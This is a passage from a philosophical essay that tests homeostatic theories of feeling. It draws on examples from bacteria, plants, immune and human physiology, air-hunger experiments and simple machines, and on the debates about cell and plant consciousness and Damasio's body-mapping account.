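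Closing its pores saves a plant water but shuts out carbon dioxide. *Engineering Drought-Responsive ABA Signaling* notes that rapid closure can preserve water but that slow reopening reduces the total carbon the plant gains. The best response is to close the pores promptly and reopen them soon after the drought ends. A plant therefore has to balance two needs, and it does so without a nervous system. Premise 2 is true of plants, although their regulation looks less like a thermostat's than the objection might suggest.

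### Immune systems

An immune response often begins with macrophages, cells that live in most tissues and detect molecules typical of microbes or debris from injured cells. They release signalling proteins called cytokines, which widen nearby blood vessels, make them leaky and attract more white blood cells. These cells release more cytokines, so inflammation tends to amplify itself and would destroy healthy tissue if nothing restrained it.

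Several processes restrain inflammation. Macrophages release interleukin-10, a cytokine that reduces the output of inflammatory cytokines. Inflammatory cytokines also act on the brain, which then signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol, and cortisol suppresses inflammation throughout the body.

Regulatory T cells also restrain immune responses. When other T cells become active, they release interleukin-2, which makes T cells multiply. Regulatory T cells depend on interleukin-2 but produce very little of it, so their numbers rise when other T cells are more active. They then hold the other T cells back, partly by using up the interleukin-2. Babies born without working regulatory T cells have immune systems that attack the gut, skin and hormone-producing glands, and many die in infancy without treatment.

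The immune system probably does not regulate inflammation around a set point. The right amount of inflammation is almost none in healthy tissue and a great deal in an infected wound. A successful response ends because the microbes have gone and restraining signals have taken over, not because inflammation has reached a target value. A body free of infection and damage is also a doubtful candidate for the target, because no immune cell measures that. Each cell responds to the signals in its neighbourhood. The set point in *E. coli* also results from a balance between opposing processes, but that balance returns the cell to the same activity each time, whereas the balance in an immune system shifts from one infection to the next.

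Homeostasis requires keeping a variable within limits, but not at a set point. Regulatory T cells and cortisol arguably keep inflammation within limits, so the immune system satisfies premise 2 on a broad reading. It is less clear that it does on a narrower reading, because inflammation is a condition of the body's tissues and not only of the immune system, so a critic would do better to choose another counterexample.

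### Unfelt regulation in the human body

Unlike bacteria and plants, people can say what they feel, and they do not notice most of the regulation in their own bodies.

An unfelt reflex regulates blood pressure. Nerve endings in the walls of the aorta and the main arteries of the neck fire faster when blood pressure stretches those walls. When a person stands up, blood pools in the legs, the pressure in these arteries falls and the nerve endings fire more slowly. Within seconds, the brainstem speeds up the heart and narrows the blood vessels, which restores the pressure. Someone who stands up too fast may feel dizzy, but this is an effect of too little blood reaching the brain and does not indicate low blood pressure in the way that thirst indicates a lack of water. In people with long-standing high blood pressure, the set point moves up and the reflex holds the pressure near the higher level.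 They often learn that their pressure is high only when someone measures it.

The pH of arterial blood normally stays between 7.35 and 7.45. Chemical buffers in the blood immediately absorb surplus acid. Faster or deeper breathing then removes carbon dioxide, which forms an acid in water, and over the following days the kidneys excrete more acid. This regulation is sometimes felt, since *Air Hunger* (2021) lists acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, as a cause of an urge to breathe. But people do not feel the buffers or kidneys working, and other things besides acidity can cause the urge to breathe.

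Hormones regulate the level of calcium in the blood. When it falls, the parathyroid glands release a hormone that draws calcium out of the bones and reduces the amount lost in urine. The hormone also makes the kidneys produce more active vitamin D, which increases the absorption of calcium from food. Active vitamin D tends to build up as long as calcium stays low, much as the heater's output keeps rising while the room is cold. Åström and Murray mention that several hormones acting together can combine proportional and integral control in this way. A person may therefore have the same kind of feedback as a well-designed heating system without feeling it. If integral feedback does not produce feeling when it regulates human calcium, a bacterium's use of it is no reason to think that the bacterium feels.

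### Automatic breathing and air hunger

Breathing allows a more direct comparison because a person regulates the same gases sometimes without any feeling and sometimes with a very strong one. Sensors in the brainstem and in the carotid bodies, small organs in the neck, respond to carbon dioxide and oxygen in the blood. The brainstem adjusts the rate and depth of breathing accordingly, and a person at rest seldom notices. Air hunger is the urge to breathe that develops during a long breath-hold. A Virginia Tech textbook calls it perhaps our most important homeostatic signal. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* describes it as the conscious result of an increasing drive to breathe when ventilation, the flow of air in and out of the lungs, cannot rise enough to satisfy that drive.

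Many physiologists once thought that air hunger depended on contractions of the breathing muscles. They pointed out that people completely paralysed by a drug could tolerate long breath-holds. *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (Banzett, Lansing and colleagues, 1990) tested this idea on four healthy volunteers, who were completely paralysed but not sedated. A ventilator gave them oxygen-rich gas in breaths of a fixed size at a fixed rate. The researchers secretly varied the carbon dioxide in the gas while the volunteers rated their air hunger every 45 seconds.

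The volunteers felt little or no air hunger when the carbon dioxide at the end of each breath was at a median of 35 torr (a unit of pressure). At a median of 44 torr, all four reported severe air hunger. A typical resting level is about 40 torr, so the change was modest. Before the paralysis, they had given the same ratings at nearly the same levels. Afterwards they described the sensation as an urge to breathe or shortness of breath, like holding one's breath, and said that paralysis had not fundamentally changed it.

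Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*, obtained the same result with three people. An inflated cuff kept the paralysing drug out of one arm, so the volunteers could signal with their fingers for the first 20 to 30 minutes. Breathlessness became severe at a mean carbon dioxide level of 46 torr when they rebreathed their own air, 52 torr when they rebreathed it with added carbon dioxide, and 42 torr when they held their breath. None of these levels differed significantly from those before paralysis, and nobody could hold their breath longer when paralysed. The two studies tested only seven people, including some of the researchers. But the effect was large, the volunteers in the first study did not know when the carbon dioxide had changed, and the two laboratories were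 independent. Breathlessness therefore does not depend on the muscles that correct the carbon dioxide level.

Air hunger does not simply follow the level of carbon dioxide either. *Air Hunger* describes studies in which researchers increased ventilation while keeping carbon dioxide constant, by adding more of it to the inhaled gas, and air hunger fell sharply. In another experiment, a volunteer held their breath to the limit and then took five breaths of gas containing 8.2 per cent oxygen and 7.5 per cent carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide in the blood rose and oxygen fell, yet the volunteer felt great relief and could hold their breath again, because the expansion of the lungs had reduced the air hunger.

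The effort of breathing does not explain air hunger either. In another experiment described in the same review, volunteers deliberately breathed about 30 litres a minute while their carbon dioxide stayed normal. A drug that partly paralysed them made breathing feel much harder, but they felt no air hunger. When raised carbon dioxide drove them to breathe about the same amount, air hunger increased along with the sense of effort. These results fit the theory that the brainstem sends a copy of its command to breathe to higher parts of the brain, and that signals from the stretching lungs reduce the copy's effect.

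The amount of carbon dioxide that causes air hunger can also change. Over one to three days, researchers raised the resting carbon dioxide level of four ventilator-dependent patients from 27 to 41 torr, and the patients' air hunger adapted to the new level. As with blood pressure, what counts as a departure depends partly on what the body is used to.

Homeostatic theorists can draw some support from these findings. Air hunger appears when automatic breathing falls short, which fits Solms's view that feeling takes over where reflexes are not enough. This suggests restricting the theory to errors that a system's automatic responses fail to remove. But a heater running at full power on a very cold night also fails to remove an error, as does a bacterium whose receptors have no free sites for methyl groups. The restriction does not work for people either. In early type 2 diabetes, blood sugar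 can stay too high for years despite extra insulin, often without the person feeling anything.

Homeostatic theorists therefore need to restrict their theories even if they consider only human beings. The control of calcium has a sensor, an error and a correction, and keeps the person alive, but the person does not feel it. Air hunger is felt, and homeostasis alone cannot explain the difference because both involve it. Solms's appeal to competing needs is one attempt to identify what does.

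### Two machines

A restriction that separates felt from unfelt regulation in people may also apply to machines, but the thermostat is too simple to test most restrictions. More demanding examples can draw on the work of the cybernetician Ross Ashby. Fernández, Maldonado and Gershenson (2013), in *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis*, explain that Ashby understood homeostasis as a reaction that keeps a system's "essential variables" inside a viability zone. If a variable leaves the zone, the system may still find new settings that bring it back. This description does not require the system to be alive.

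The first machine is a simulated agent that moves around a virtual landscape. The program stores one number each for the agent's energy, water and temperature. Energy and water fall by one point with every step, and temperature rises in the sun and falls in the shade. At each step the agent reads the three numbers, calculates how far each is from its target, and heads for food, water or shade depending on which need is most urgent. If any number goes outside its limits, the run ends. Solms and colleagues have built a more elaborate agent of this kind. Such an agent detects and corrects departures in several variables, but the variables are only numbers in a computer's memory. When a run ends, the computer is unharmed and can start the agent again.

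The second is a robot that has to maintain its own power supply and parts. It measures its battery charge, motor temperature and joint wear. It returns to a charging station when the battery is low, slows down when the motors are hot, and replaces joints when they wear out. If it didn't do these things, it would break down, whether or not an observer had decided that a low battery was bad for it. But unlike a cell, which soon decays when it runs out of energy, the robot can sit for a year with a flat battery and work again once someone charges it. It also uses parts from a factory, whereas a cell makes most of its own.

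Animals have both competing needs and a body that can be damaged. The simulated agent has competing needs but no such body. The robot has a body to maintain, but it might do so with three simple thermostat-like devices, one each for charge, heat and wear, without ever weighing one need against another. A theory that requires competing needs for feeling can therefore classify the two machines differently from one that requires a body at risk.

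| System | What it senses | What it compares this with | What it changes | Is the regulation felt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | Temperature of the room | The position of a contact | Heating | Almost certainly not |
| *E. coli* (chemotaxis) | Attractant, through the activity of its receptors | A level that depends on the rates of two enzymes | Methylation of the receptors | Disputed |
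| *E. coli* (acidity) | pH inside the cell | A range of about pH 7 to 8 | Its internal pH | Disputed |
| Plant in a drought | Abscisic acid | A threshold at which the hormone overcomes the phosphatases | Water in the guard cells, and so the size of the pores | Disputed |
| Immune system | Microbes, damaged tissue and signals from other cells | No clear set point | Inflammation and the numbers of its own cells | Not by the person, apart from effects such as soreness |
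| Blood-pressure reflex | Stretching of artery walls | A level that can shift over time | Heart rate and width of blood vessels | No |
| Blood pH | Acidity and carbon dioxide | A range of 7.35 to 7.45 | Breathing and the acid in urine | Mostly not |
| Blood calcium | Calcium, in the parathyroid glands | A normal level | Release from bone, loss in urine and absorption from food | No |
| Automatic breathing | Carbon dioxide and oxygen | Levels that can shift over time | Rate and depth of breathing | Seldom |
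| Air hunger | The drive to breathe and the stretching of the lungs | Each other | Deliberate behaviour | Yes |
| Simulated agent | Numbers for energy, water and temperature | Targets in the program | Where it goes | Depends on the theory |
| Self-maintaining robot | Charge, heat and wear | Limits in its program | Charging, speed and parts | Depends on the theory |

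## Accepting that cells, plants or thermostats feel

One reply to the overgeneration objection is to deny premise 3 and accept that simple self-regulating systems feel. Some biologists and philosophers already believe this, for reasons that have little to do with defending homeostatic theories. If their reasons are good, these systems are not counterexamples to homeostatic theories.

### Sentient cells

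In *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind* (2016), Arthur Reber, a psychologist known for research on implicit learning, proposed as an axiom that any organism with flexible cell walls, sensitivity to its surroundings and the ability to move about has the foundations of mind. The idea came to him while he was watching a caterpillar eat a basil plant. In a footnote, he excluded plants and fungi because they have rigid cell walls and stay put. The philosopher Paco Calvo objected that this was a prejudice in favour of animals, and Reber later dropped the exclusion. In *The CBC theory and its entailments* (2023; CBC stands for "cellular basis of consciousness"), Reber, Miller and colleagues, including the plant cell biologist František Baluška, hold that all living things are conscious and that nothing else is.

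Much of their case is that bacteria learn, remember, navigate, make decisions and cooperate, sometimes at risk to themselves. They argue that if bacteria were unfeeling mechanisms, each of these abilities would have had to evolve separately, whereas sentience from the start would account for all of them. Reber also thinks that bacteria need feelings to tell good from bad. In Reber's imagined dialogue on the Oxford University Press blog (2019), a tuberculosis bacterium asks how it could absorb lactose and avoid strong salt if lactose did not feel good and the salt did not hurt.

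The equations that describe chemotaxis refute the claim that a bacterium must feel in order to steer. In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) point out that a fairly simple set of differential equations describes everything a bacterium does to choose its direction. They conclude that this leaves no place for consciousness, but the example of the burnt finger shows that this conclusion goes too far.

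Other abilities on the list also have simpler explanations. Robinson and colleagues find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn to associate one thing with another. Some bacteria do respond to one change as if a second were about to follow, but this is because the two changes, in oxygen and temperature for example, often occurred together in their ancestors' surroundings. Natural selection favoured mutations that happened to link the two responses, so no individual bacterium had to learn the link.

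Single cells can also find their way through mazes, which looks like foresight. *Debunking a myth* (Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which social amoebae and human cancer cells did this by breaking down the attractant around them. This lowered the concentration ahead of them and created a gradient they could follow round corners to the source.

Reber and colleagues use "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" interchangeably, which makes their evidence look stronger than it is. Storing information and acting on it is cognition in a broad sense, but it is evidence of feeling only if cognition requires feeling, which is the point in dispute.

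Reber's other main argument is the "emergentist's dilemma". If birds were the first sentient animals, their ancestors felt nothing, so some change must have made feeling possible. Nobody has identified a property of neurons that could explain this change. Reber and colleagues avoid the problem by arguing that the first cells were sentient, and add that evolution rarely discards what works.

But evolution also produces new features, as Mallatt and his co-authors point out in a commentary replying to Reber. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) treats sensing as one such feature, which appeared early and needs neither a nervous system nor sentience. The cellular theory also faces the dilemma at the origin of life, when unfeeling chemicals would have given rise to a feeling cell. Reber admits that the theory needs a miracle too, though "a very small one". Reber and colleagues expect the explanation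 to involve the cell's internal skeleton, membrane and receptors working together, and Baluška, Miller and Reber discuss these structures in more detail in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* (2021). But listing the parts does not explain why their joint activity should feel like anything, and Reber makes the same complaint about theories based on neurons.

If every cell feels, each person's body is made of trillions of cells that also feel. Mallatt and colleagues object that brain injuries diminish a person's consciousness but the loss of other cells does not. Reber has suggested that some of the cells' consciousness passed to the nervous system when it evolved, while each cell kept its own, but he calls this speculative. Robinson and colleagues also report the objection that the brain could not do so much unconsciously if each of its nerve cells were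 conscious. This objection is less persuasive, because a cell might have a feeling that the person does not share.

Homeostatic theorists who accept that every cell feels must still explain why a person feels air hunger but not the regulation of blood calcium. On their view, the cells that control breathing and the cells that control blood calcium all feel, so the cells' feelings cannot explain the difference. These theorists therefore still need a restriction on which kinds of regulation a person feels.

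### Lane's proposal about membranes

The biochemist Nick Lane proposes a more specific physical basis for feeling in cells, the electromagnetic field that a cell's membrane generates. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Lane argues that feelings are real and that they evolved, so natural selection must have acted on something physical, which scientists should be able to measure.

A bacterium passes electrons from its food to oxygen and uses the energy to maintain a voltage across its membrane, the membrane potential. That voltage drives the production of ATP, the molecule that powers much of the cell's chemistry. Anything that disturbs the chemistry, such as a lack of food, oxygen or iron, too much heat, or a virus, therefore tends to affect the voltage. Lane, Peng and Rodriguez (2024), in *What is a feeling*, argue that this makes the membrane potential uniquely sensitive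 to the overall state of the cell. Genetic responses take minutes or hours, but a cell has to decide at once whether to move or stay. The fields from its membrane could give it an immediate reading of its overall state. Lane and colleagues propose that a feeling is a field of this kind.

Lane and colleagues extend the idea to animals through mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy and descend from bacteria. Volatile anaesthetics suppress complex I, a group of mitochondrial proteins that handles electrons. They calculate that magnetic fields from complex I could reach hundreds of microtesla, several times the strength of the Earth's field. At distances of 1 to 10 micrometres, such fields could affect the channels that make neurons fire.

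Homeostatic theorists might welcome this proposal, since it links feeling to a single measure of how well an organism is faring. Researchers could also test parts of it by looking for the fields and checking whether they influence neurons, although Lane warns that such measurements are difficult and easily produce artefacts. Anaesthetics may simply deprive the brain of energy, a possibility that Lane calls dull but worth knowing about.

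Even if the fields exist and do what Lane expects, it would not follow that they are feelings. A cell benefits from a fast reading of its state because it acts on that reading, so natural selection would favour the reading whether or not it felt like anything. Lane's argument shows that feelings have a physical basis if they have been selected, but not that every physical process with the right function is a feeling.

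### The case for plants

The idea that plants feel is much older than the current debate. Parovel (2026), in *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, describes a book on the mental life of plants by Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli). One of Fechner's examples is a toothwort that fell down a mine and grew a 20-metre stem towards the light, when the usual length is 20 to 30 centimetres. Critics said that plants cannot feel because they have no nerves, and Fechner replied that violins need strings to make music but flutes do not.

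Fechner was right that something can do a job without the parts that do it elsewhere, as a flute makes music without strings. But we know flutes make music because we can hear them, and we have no comparable way to check whether a plant feels. The analogy therefore shows only that a plant's lack of nerves does not settle whether it feels.

Trewavas (2016), in *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants*, makes a modern case for plants. A Venus flytrap closes if something touches its trigger hairs twice within 20 seconds and begins to secrete digestive enzymes after five touches. If it has caught something unsuitable, it opens again within a day, which Trewavas takes as evidence that the plant corrects errors and acts with intention. Plants also regulate their temperature. The leaves of many trees and shrubs, from the subtropics to the northern forests, stay at about 21.4 ± 2.2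 °C during the growing season. The plants do this by adjusting their pores, the position of their leaves and, more slowly, leaf hairs and wax. Trewavas notes that nobody knows what controls the choice among these methods.

Trewavas also compares the network of interacting proteins in human cells with the nervous system of a roundworm. In both, components have about seven connections on average, and a few have many more. Trewavas thinks any network this complex will be conscious. However, the argument relies on defining consciousness as awareness of the outside world, so that any organism that senses and responds has some. Plants are conscious in that sense, as is anything that responds to a stimulus, but whether plants feel remains an open question.

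### The case against plants

Mallatt and colleagues reply to twelve claims about plant consciousness, several of which rely on electrical signals in plants. Plant action potentials (brief, self-propagating changes in voltage) travel at 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.5 to 100 in animals. They also move salts out of cells, which suggests that they mainly help to control water. A wounded plant produces a different signal, the closest thing it has to an animal's injury signal. It travels at about a millimetre per second, whereas even the slow injury signals in human nerves travel at 0.5 to 2 metres per second. It fades as it spreads, and the plant needs ten minutes to several hours before it can generate another.

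Slowness alone is weak evidence against feeling in plants, since a slow organism might have slow feelings. A more important difference is that signals in a brain pass back and forth between regions, and nobody has recorded such electrical signalling in a plant. Mallatt and colleagues consider this two-way signalling necessary for consciousness. How much its absence counts against plant feeling depends on whether Mallatt and colleagues are right, and their evidence comes from animals with brains.

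Some botanists have suggested that the tip of the root acts as a brain. Mallatt and colleagues object that the cells there are immature and do not stay long. In maize, growth replaces all the cells in the proposed command centre about every 4.7 hours, which would make it hard to maintain a stable network.

They also dispute that plants plan ahead. Roots and climbing stems follow traces of light, water or chemicals, and researchers have not yet run an experiment that removes the trail. By contrast, certain jumping spiders can plan a route to prey that they can no longer see. In one experiment, a spider looked down from a cylinder at two perches, one with prey on it, and then had to climb down and choose between two winding paths. Clear plastic around the prey contained its scent. The spiders usually chose the path to the prey two to four times as often as the other path.

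Plants exchange chemical signals and distinguish self from non-self, but bacteria do the first and immune systems do the second, so neither ability is good evidence of consciousness unless all living things are conscious. Mallatt and colleagues add that some claims about plants are speculations based on other speculations. They also find no evidence that plants form internal maps of their surroundings, which they consider a mark of one kind of consciousness.

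Defenders of plant consciousness have continued to disagree with sceptics. *Plant intelligence dux* (2024), a reply to a different critique, argues that sceptics have no justification for treating a botanist's early remarks about a generalised plant consciousness as merely describing responses to stimuli. Robinson and colleagues object that Reber and colleagues declare plants conscious without citing the publications that conclude otherwise.

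### Learning

In the best-known experiment on learning in plants, from 2016, Monica Gagliano and colleagues grew pea seedlings in Y-shaped mazes with fans and lights at the ends of the arms. Pea seedlings grow towards light, but wind does not normally affect their direction of growth. For three days, a fan blew before a light came on, either in the same arm or in the opposite one. When the seedlings reached the fork, the fan alone affected which arm the trained ones entered but had no such effect on untrained ones. This would be classical conditioning, the kind of learning by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a bell.

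In 2020, Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants, analysed the results without knowing which training each plant had received, and did not find the effect. Mallatt and colleagues take this as a sign of problems with the original controls. They add that a review of earlier studies, mostly from the 1960s, found mixed results and no successful replication of the positive ones.

They also criticize a study of wild strawberries. The researchers grew the plants with nutrient-rich soil in either light or shade, then offered them lit and shaded patches without the nutrients. Plants trained in the light put significantly more biomass into lit patches, as predicted, but not more offshoots. In plants trained in the shade, the relationship between number and biomass was reversed, though not quite statistically significant. The researchers also sprayed some plants with a chemical meant to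 erase what they had learned, and the only significant effect was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Mallatt and colleagues argue that even if plants turn out to learn by association, this would not show that they feel, because a rat's spinal cord can learn this way after surgeons have cut it off from the brain. When researchers repeatedly gave a mild shock to the leg before a pain-reducing shock to the tail, the leg shock alone came to reduce the tail's response to heat. In another experiment, a disconnected cord learned to hold up a leg for longer to avoid a shock. This is operant learning, in which the consequences of an action change later behaviour, and which nobody has found in plants.

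The comparison works only if the isolated cord feels nothing. Most scientists accept this, but someone who thinks every cell is sentient would not. For everyone else, the experiments are a good reason not to infer feeling from simple learning.

Mallatt and colleagues instead propose operant learning as a marker of feelings, specifically learning an entirely new behaviour that uses the whole body, as when a rat learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. They find this only in vertebrates, arthropods, and cephalopods such as octopuses. Such learning may be good evidence that these animals feel, but its absence in plants is weaker evidence that plants do not, because a plant with feelings might have no use for it.

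### Anaesthetics

Anaesthetics seem to offer a more direct test, because they abolish feeling in people and also affect plants. In 2018, Ken Yokawa, Baluška and colleagues reported that Venus flytraps exposed to ether no longer closed when touched, because they no longer produced the necessary action potentials. Anaesthetics also stopped the movements of mimosa leaves and pea tendrils. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) notes that ether stops a plant from responding without killing its cells, and that researchers can anaesthetise single cells too. Reber and colleagues ask why an organism that feels no pain would be sensitive to drugs that block pain, and why some plants make anaesthetics when wounded.

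Robinson and colleagues answer both questions. In animals, anaesthetics act mainly on ion channels and certain receptors. Plant cells have some of the same components, so the drugs can disrupt them whether or not the plant feels. Plants make substances such as morphine, cocaine and nicotine, which deter or sedate animals that eat the plant. The plant stores these substances in sealed compartments or special cells and releases them when an animal breaks the tissue. Barriers protect the neighbouring living cells, so the substances do not affect the plant itself.

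Stopping a response is also different from stopping a feeling. Banzett and colleagues' paralysed volunteers could not move their muscles to breathe, yet they felt severe air hunger. We know that ether removes feeling in people because they report no pain or memory afterwards. A flytrap gives no report, so an experimenter observes only that the trap stays open. Lane asks whether an amoeba that anaesthetics can make unconscious must have been conscious before, but concedes that the experiments prove nothing. Calling the amoeba unconscious rather than unresponsive already assumes that it was conscious.

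Premise 1 needs support, and the evidence from learning and anaesthetics provides little, though this doesn't show that plants feel nothing. A homeostatic theorist who says that a plant feels drought is inferring this from the theory, so they cannot also use the plant as evidence for the theory.

### Affect without feeling

One compromise is to say that cells and plants have affects but do not feel them. Drought is bad for a plant, and the plant acts to limit the damage, so on this view it is in a state with valence, but there is nothing it is like to be in that state. Damasio and Damasio similarly describe the sensing and responding of cells and plants as covert, and Thompson distinguishes a cell's responding to value from feeling it.

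Forsman and Jussila (2026), in *Plant emotion revisited*, develop the compromise for plants. They coin the term *emotus plantarum* for a signalling system that coordinates a plant's responses to its surroundings, as emotions do in animals. They model it on "core affect", which the psychologist James Russell described as a bodily state that varies in how pleasant and how arousing it is. People can be conscious of core affect as a simple feeling, but some human emotional processes happen automatically and without awareness. Forsman and Jussila suggest that plants have processes like these automatic ones. In their view, plants have no brain, so they do not feel or experience anything.

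Unfelt regulation in people offers some support for this idea. If a low level of blood calcium counts as an unfelt affect, there is no obvious reason to deny that plants have unfelt affects too. It is less clear that calling them emotions adds anything to the physiological explanation. Forsman and Jussila propose to detect *emotus plantarum* by measuring electrical signals, but botanists already measure these signals and explain their function without mentioning emotion. To be useful, the new term would have to lead to a prediction that the existing account does not make, such as that one underlying state biases a plant's responses to drought, heat and insects all at once.

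The compromise replies to the overgeneration objection by accepting premise 3 and giving up premise 1. It claims that homeostasis is sufficient for affect rather than for feeling, so bacteria and plants are not counterexamples. But the original problem was to explain why some regulation is felt and some is not, and the compromise restates it as the problem of why some affects are felt and some are not. Forsman and Jussila answer that the brain makes the difference. This cannot be the whole answer, because the brain also takes part in regulation that nobody feels, such as the control of blood pressure.

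The distinction is still useful because it lets a homeostatic theorist explain what makes a state good or bad for an organism before explaining why anything feels good or bad. It is misleading only if the first explanation is presented as the second.

### Thermostats and other machines

Reber and those who argue that plants feel could be right even if no thermostat feels anything. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers gives reasons to take seriously the idea that a thermostat could be conscious.

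Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, suggests that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. Information here means a state selected from a set of possible states, where the differences between them have effects. For example, the brain's visual system distinguishes colours along three dimensions, and a person's experiences of colour also vary along three dimensions. If all information has an experiential aspect, simple systems have simple experiences. Chalmers considers a thermostat with three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. It would have three different experiences with no further structure, even simpler than seeing plain black, white or grey.

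Chalmers then asks where consciousness would disappear as we move from people to dogs, mice, fish, slugs and simple networks. A mouse makes fewer distinctions than a person and presumably has a simpler experience. The same reasoning applies at each later step, and Chalmers sees nothing that experience obviously requires and a thermostat lacks. Any cut-off would seem arbitrary. Chalmers also doubts that consciousness, unlike baldness, can have borderline cases, so a theory with a cut-off would imply that adding one component to an unconscious system could make it conscious. Finally, Chalmers regards experience as a fundamental property, like mass or charge, and the known fundamental properties are found throughout the universe.

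Chalmers answers the objection that a thermostat is not alive with a thought experiment. Suppose that surgeons replaced a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that did the same job, and that the person's experience changed along the way, for instance from red to blue. Switching some small part of the brain between neurons and chips would then change red to blue and back. The person could not notice, because the brain would still do everything it did before. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could pay attention to such a change and miss it, and concludes that the material makes no difference. This would undermine the claim that only living tissue can support experience, but it does not show that a thermostat has any, since a thermostat is not organised like a brain.

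The sliding-scale argument is suggestive, but simpler systems may lack something that feeling requires, even if we cannot identify it. Chalmers leaves open whether a thermostat is conscious, and allows that only some kinds of information may have an experiential aspect.

Even if Chalmers is right, homeostatic theorists gain little. The thermostat would have experiences because it distinguishes temperatures, not because it corrects them, so a thermometer that controlled nothing might have them too. Chalmers also mentions a compact-disc player and a car engine, and says that a rock would contain systems with experiences. Regulation would then be sufficient for experience only because everything that regulates also carries information. The thermostat's experiences also would not have to be good or bad. It might have something like a flash of grey when the room is cold without minding the cold,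 and this would not be a feeling under the definition of feeling as a felt affect.

Chalmers also warns against treating such cases as explanations. *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* argues that a thermostat would do nearly as well as the small artificial network that the philosopher Dan Lloyd uses as a model of consciousness. It adds that even if both were conscious, we would be no closer to knowing why their processing gives rise to experience.

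Chalmers's view covers machines as well. If all information has an experiential aspect, the thermostat, the simulated agent with its three numbers, and the self-maintaining robot all have experiences of some kind. Trewavas also accepts that an artificial network with the same kind of structure as a cell's would probably be conscious.

Reber, by contrast, denies that machines feel, which is difficult to reconcile with the argument from behaviour. Reber points out that a program can beat people at poker without knowing anything about poker. But programs also learn, remember, navigate and make decisions, and Reber and colleagues cite these same abilities as evidence that bacteria are conscious. If a program can do these things without feeling, perhaps a bacterium can too.

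Reber and colleagues therefore need to identify something else that cells have and machines lack. They name three requirements: a membrane as a boundary, a system that combines and assesses information across the whole cell, and a usable memory. They say that only living cells meet all three. Yet the self-maintaining robot could have a casing, a controller that combines its sensor readings, and a memory. If the boundary must be a biological membrane, the robot is excluded, but they have not explained why a membrane should matter to feeling when a casing does not.

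Lane suggests that feelings are the fields that membranes generate as they power a cell. If so, thermostats and simulated agents have no feelings, but an artificial cell with a working membrane might. This reason for excluding thermostats and simulated agents is only as strong as the case for identifying feelings with fields.

Reber and colleagues also use the overgeneration objection against other theories. They reject integrated information theory partly because, as they read it, it would make a shaken beaker of sand conscious, and they expect their readers to find this absurd. Many people find the idea of a conscious bacterium absurd too. Reber and colleagues may be right to ask people to set that intuition aside, but they then need more than intuition to exclude the sand and the thermostat.

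## Restricting the claim to systems that map their own bodies

Damasio denies that homeostasis is sufficient for feeling, and agrees with critics that bacteria and plants feel nothing. Damasio and Damasio say that bacteria and plants sense and respond intelligently, but think that neither can represent its own condition. A bacterium that runs short of food changes how it swims without representing itself as short of food. An organism with a nervous system can make maps and images of its own parts, and Damasio and Damasio trace feeling to this ability. They reject Reber and Baluška's view that all cells are conscious, because it does not explain how a cell could produce such images.

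Damasio's account has two conditions, which he usually presents together. The first is mapping, in which the nervous system represents the state of the body. The second is what he calls comingling, a close mixing of nerve signals with the chemistry of the surrounding body. The two conditions rule out different systems, and Damasio's reply to the overgeneration objection depends on how they are related.

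### From the organs to the brain

The vagus nerve connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs, gut and other internal organs. Singer and Damasio (2025) report in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* that 80% of its fibres are afferent, meaning they carry signals towards the brain. The other 20% carry commands to the organs. Receptors on the afferent fibres respond to stretching, temperature, injury and chemicals such as glucose and carbon dioxide.

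Inside the nerve, fibres from different organs lie mixed together. They end in the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cluster of neurons in the lower brainstem, where their signals form an orderly map of the organs. The brainstem passes the information to the insula, a region of the cerebral cortex that contains another map.

A second route runs through the spinal cord. Thin fibres from most tissues end in a layer of the cord called lamina I, and other neurons carry their signals up to the brainstem and cortex. Singer and Damasio suggest that the vagus mostly carries signals about the normal running of the organs, whereas the spinal route carries urgent signals of pain and damage, but they say this division needs more research.

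The two routes converge in the upper brainstem. Damasio and Carvalho (2013), in *The nature of feelings*, identify this as the lowest point where the nervous system can combine signals from the whole body into one map. They think that this map probably provides a basis for feeling, and that the insula only refines it. Their best evidence is a patient who lost the insula on both sides of the brain to a viral infection but still felt pain, pleasure, itch, hunger, thirst, happiness and sadness.

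Berntson and Khalsa (2021), in *Neural Circuits of Interoception*, emphasise the cortex's role in recognising the body's internal states. This is compatible with locating feeling in the brainstem if recognising a state takes more than feeling it. The location matters for other animals. A theory that required an insula would deny feeling to fish, whereas one that required only a brainstem could include them, because the brainstem has changed little over vertebrate evolution.

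### Mapping without comingling

A map shows the size and location of a disturbance. It can start and stop a correction. When blood sugar falls, for example, the brain registers the change and starts a search for food, then stops the search once a meal has restored the level.

Damasio and Carvalho acknowledge that none of this has to be felt, and suggest that body maps evolved before feelings did. On their view, a map is necessary for feeling but not sufficient. They have not fully identified the other conditions, but they mention wakefulness and the intensity of the disturbance. A slight disturbance activates few nerve fibres and may need no correction, a moderate one triggers an automatic response, and a major one activates so many fibres that the person feels it.

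The requirement for a map explains why people do not feel their blood calcium being regulated, since the parathyroid glands can do this without a map in the brain.

Whether the requirement excludes bacteria depends on what counts as a map. The methylation of a bacterium's receptors reflects the attractant it has recently encountered and affects where it swims next. If any internal state that tracks something and guides behaviour were a map, the bacterium would have one. Damasio needs a stricter definition that excludes methylation, on which a map combines representations of different parts of the body.

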